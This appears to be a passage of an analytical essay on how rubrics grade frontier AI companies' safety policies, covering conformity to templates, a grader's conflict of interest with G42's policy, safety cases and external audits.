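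Stelling and colleagues took their standard mainly from other industries, but the framework they adapted also draws on emerging practices in AI. They note that many of their criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts. Their first criterion is whether a policy covers the main risks in the literature, with further credit for showing that it hasn't missed any that experts highlight. A company that worried about a danger nobody had written about would earn no marks for that under this criterion, but it could earn some for searching for unknown risks, which is worth 5% of the total.

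The clearest traces of common practice are in the graders' comments. In their summary of Amazon's weaknesses, they complain that the company has only one threshold for each risk and hasn't explained why it doesn't use several levels "as other companies do". They call this a sign of immaturity relative to other companies. They make a similar comment about Google DeepMind, which scored 25% on defining its thresholds in words, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 50%.

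Several levels may well be better, since they let a company strengthen its safeguards gradually. But the checklist for this criterion requires at least one indicator per risk, and a company might sensibly set a single low threshold and apply strong safeguards to every model above it. It shouldn't be marked down just because other companies do it differently. The effect on the scores is small, since 25 points on this criterion add only about half a point to the total.

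The rubric largely avoids using common practice as its standard. Under the checklist, graders must not judge whether a company's thresholds and safeguards are adequate by comparing them with other companies' risk tolerance. This rules out reasoning that could lower standards across the industry. Many criteria also require things that no company does, so a company can't score highly just by matching its peers.

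### Copying a template

A company could still get a high score by matching the rubric, since Stelling and colleagues don't judge whether the commitments in a policy are well designed. They also publish specific suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company could go through its 65 suggestions and add a passage for each. They recognise that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

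A company can find much of the wording for its safety policy in METR's fill-in template. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a threshold that a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This threshold has the merit of being measurable, and a company that pasted it into its policy would probably gain marks for having a quantitative threshold. But METR warns in the template that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient for the thresholds they accompany, and a company could copy the thresholds and safeguards while leaving out that warning.

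Even so, a good template is a better benchmark than the average of other companies' policies. It doesn't become weaker when companies weaken their policies, and it can include protections that no company has adopted yet. It can also include reasons for each requirement, which critics can examine. But any mistake in the template will spread to everyone who uses it. If twelve companies each choose their own way of testing for dangerous capabilities, one of them may notice something that the others miss. This is less likely if all twelve follow the same checklist.

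Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning, which is one of their two main defences against the charge that they reward conformity. It is harder for a company to get away with copying if people read the reasoning and not just the scores.

Their other defence is that companies can reach some goals by different paths. For security and for safeguards against misuse, a company gets the higher of two scores, one for outside verification and one for its own description and proof. A company can also leave out some major risks if its justification is strong enough.

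These alternatives are a good idea, but they made no difference to any company's score on security or misuse. No company scored more than 25% for outside verification in either area, and the ordinary path always gave at least as high a score. No company qualified for the exception on risks, which requires a score above 50% for justifying exclusions. The highest score was OpenAI's 50%. So the rubric allows for companies that do things differently, but nobody has yet tested how well this works.

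Stelling and colleagues also expect that policies that score high on their criteria would do well on more abstract rubrics, such as the one from Alaga and colleagues. This is probably true for sincere companies, since a company that has thought carefully about risk tends to have more to write about it. Developer A shows how the expectation could be wrong, and it is more likely to be wrong once companies start writing their policies with the criteria in mind. Experts could test it by grading the same twelve policies for credibility without seeing the existing scores.

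Neither kind of rubric is better in every way. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria identify what a company should improve but not how. Stelling and colleagues tell companies exactly how, which is more useful both to companies that want to improve and to those that only want a better score.

### When graders help to write the policy

If graders help write a company's policy, the company doesn't have to guess what they want. Stelling and colleagues ranked G42's policy third of twelve, and they disclose beside their overall results that their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to it.

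G42's lead over most other companies comes almost entirely from one of the four dimensions.

| Dimension | G42 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% |

Without its governance score, G42 would fall from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. According to G42, governance is one of the two areas that SaferAI and METR helped to shape. This is consistent with SaferAI having steered the policy towards its own rubric, but also with it having simply given good advice. Companies can borrow most from other industries on governance, so outside advisers can probably help most there.

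The scores themselves don't look like favouritism. G42 scored zero on two criteria, naming the people responsible for each risk and planning to develop measures against loss of control. If SaferAI had been trying to write a policy that scored well on its own criteria, it would probably not have left these out.

G42's score of 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with its policy seems generous. The graders gave its internal audits, which also check compliance, only 25%, reasoning that checking compliance is different from assessing whether safeguards work. The same objection should apply to the external audits. But if the graders had given those 50%, G42's total would have fallen by only about one point, and it would still have come third.

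SaferAI's involvement also affects what other companies learn from the study. G42 scores highest on three criteria, including its management committee for risk, where no other company comes close. These provisions therefore count towards the peer ceiling and become examples for others to follow, so SaferAI may in effect be recommending its own advice. The advice could still be good, but its appearance in G42's policy is weaker evidence that companies would choose it for themselves.

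The simplest solution is for someone else to score any policy that a grader has worked on. Because Stelling and colleagues publish their checklists, another team could regrade G42's policy without designing a new rubric. It might be hard to find a team with no ties of its own, since few people have the expertise and METR helped G42 too. A ban on graders advising companies would be cleaner, but companies would lose help from some of the people who know most about writing these policies.

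### Keeping description and grading apart

The authors of catalogues and rubrics could do several things to make it harder to confuse what companies do with what they should do.

Reviews of safety policies could report what all the policies lack as well as what they share. Stelling and colleagues already do this in each part of their results. They find, for example, that no policy sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. They also find that hardly any company has a process for discovering risks it hasn't thought of. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, on the grounds that its list was almost certainly incomplete, but its current policy does not. A catalogue of common elements would not have recorded this change, because only OpenAI had made the commitment.

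Any policy omits countless things, so choosing which omissions to report means deciding what policies ought to contain. METR could limit this problem by using a list that someone else has written. It already prints the relevant passages from the EU Code and California's law beside each element, so it could add a section on requirements in the Code that no policy meets. The report would then be slightly less descriptive, and companies that have never signed the Code might complain.

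Authors could also state where each part of their standard comes from. A label on each of the 65 criteria could show whether it came from aviation, a survey of experts, the practice of AI companies or the graders' own judgement. Readers who distrusted one of these sources could then ignore the criteria based on it. METR could similarly write above its table that the list of elements came from three companies' policies in 2024. The only drawbacks would be the extra space and perhaps some loss of authority, since a few criteria would turn out to have weak origins. Stating the sources would help people argue about the standard, though it wouldn't improve the standard itself.

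Graders could accept equivalent alternatives on every criterion, as the EU Code does for security measures. Developer B could then argue that it doesn't need to protect model weights because it has none. But graders would have to decide which alternatives are equivalent, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim that theirs were. Cohere, for instance, leaves out the risk of AI systems replicating themselves because it considers the research on this immature. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for justifying its exclusions, but a more sympathetic grader might have accepted the argument. Scores would become harder to compare, and graders would need more expertise. It would help to require companies to show that an alternative works before it earns any credit.

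### Judging the argument for safety

A more radical change would be to judge the company's argument that its model is safe, instead of grading the list of parts. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how companies could use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. (Buhl also co-wrote the UK paper on emerging practices.) They specify that a safety case is not a checklist of best practices the developer has followed.

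A safety case has four components: the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which it holds. In one illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the system isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous abilities. The argument allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. If the system improves by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

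Developer A would find this much harder than satisfying a rubric. Buhl and colleagues write that, besides showing that it followed its own policy, a developer must explain why following the policy avoids unacceptable risk, and in particular why models below its thresholds are safe enough to release. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so A would have to convince them that it was acceptable to help one determined novice in five make a biological weapon.

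In older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety used to mean following specific rules about how to design a product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't encourage developers to think about the safety of the whole system. This was part of the reason these industries adopted safety cases. AI companies that followed a detailed rubric could likewise fail to consider the whole system.

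However, Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, and in the UK they are a recognised best practice. So one of the main reasons to trust safety cases over common practice in frontier AI is that they are commonly used elsewhere.

Critics also warn that a safety case can give false assurance, since safety cases are hard to write well and to review properly. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field of safety assurance, describe the danger of "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided. They find some signs of this in work on frontier AI. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no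 argument connecting the two. Other researchers have suggested turning successful arguments into fixed standards, which would make safety cases into another template.

Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to developers writing the safety case only when they are about to release a model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during testing. An AI developer should similarly have to explain its choices about training data and methods, some of which it makes long before there is a model to test. This seems right, but it would make safety cases longer and more expensive, and reviewers would need to understand much more of the company's work.

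A safety case covers one system, while a policy covers all of a company's frontier models, so safety cases couldn't replace policy grades. But graders could check whether a policy requires a safety case before each major decision, what the case has to show, and who reviews it. They would then need to read some of the cases, because a company could promise safety cases and write bad ones.

### Letting auditors inside

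Outsiders can judge only a limited amount from published documents, even well-written ones. Stelling and colleagues say that assessing the quality of a company's processes would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended. An auditor with such access to Developer A might find test results showing that its models were already helping novices while still well below the threshold.

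Alaga and colleagues suggest that auditors could also interview staff, review financial documents and watch safety tests or run their own. This would be especially useful for judging whether a company is likely to keep its promises. For example, a policy might give a safety team the power to delay a release, while everyone on the team knows that using that power would end their careers. An auditor could find this out by talking to them.

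Audits are slow, expensive and dependent on the company's cooperation. They could also lead to the same conformity, though with better evidence, if auditors used an existing rubric as a checklist. To avoid this, the company would have to ask its auditors whether its safeguards are good enough, not just whether it has followed its procedures.

Auditors with access to confidential information will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. An auditor who discovers that a company's thresholds are too high could then be unable to tell anyone outside the company. The company and the auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what the auditor may publish, excluding trade secrets and details that would help attackers. The company is more likely to accept such terms before it knows what the auditor will find.
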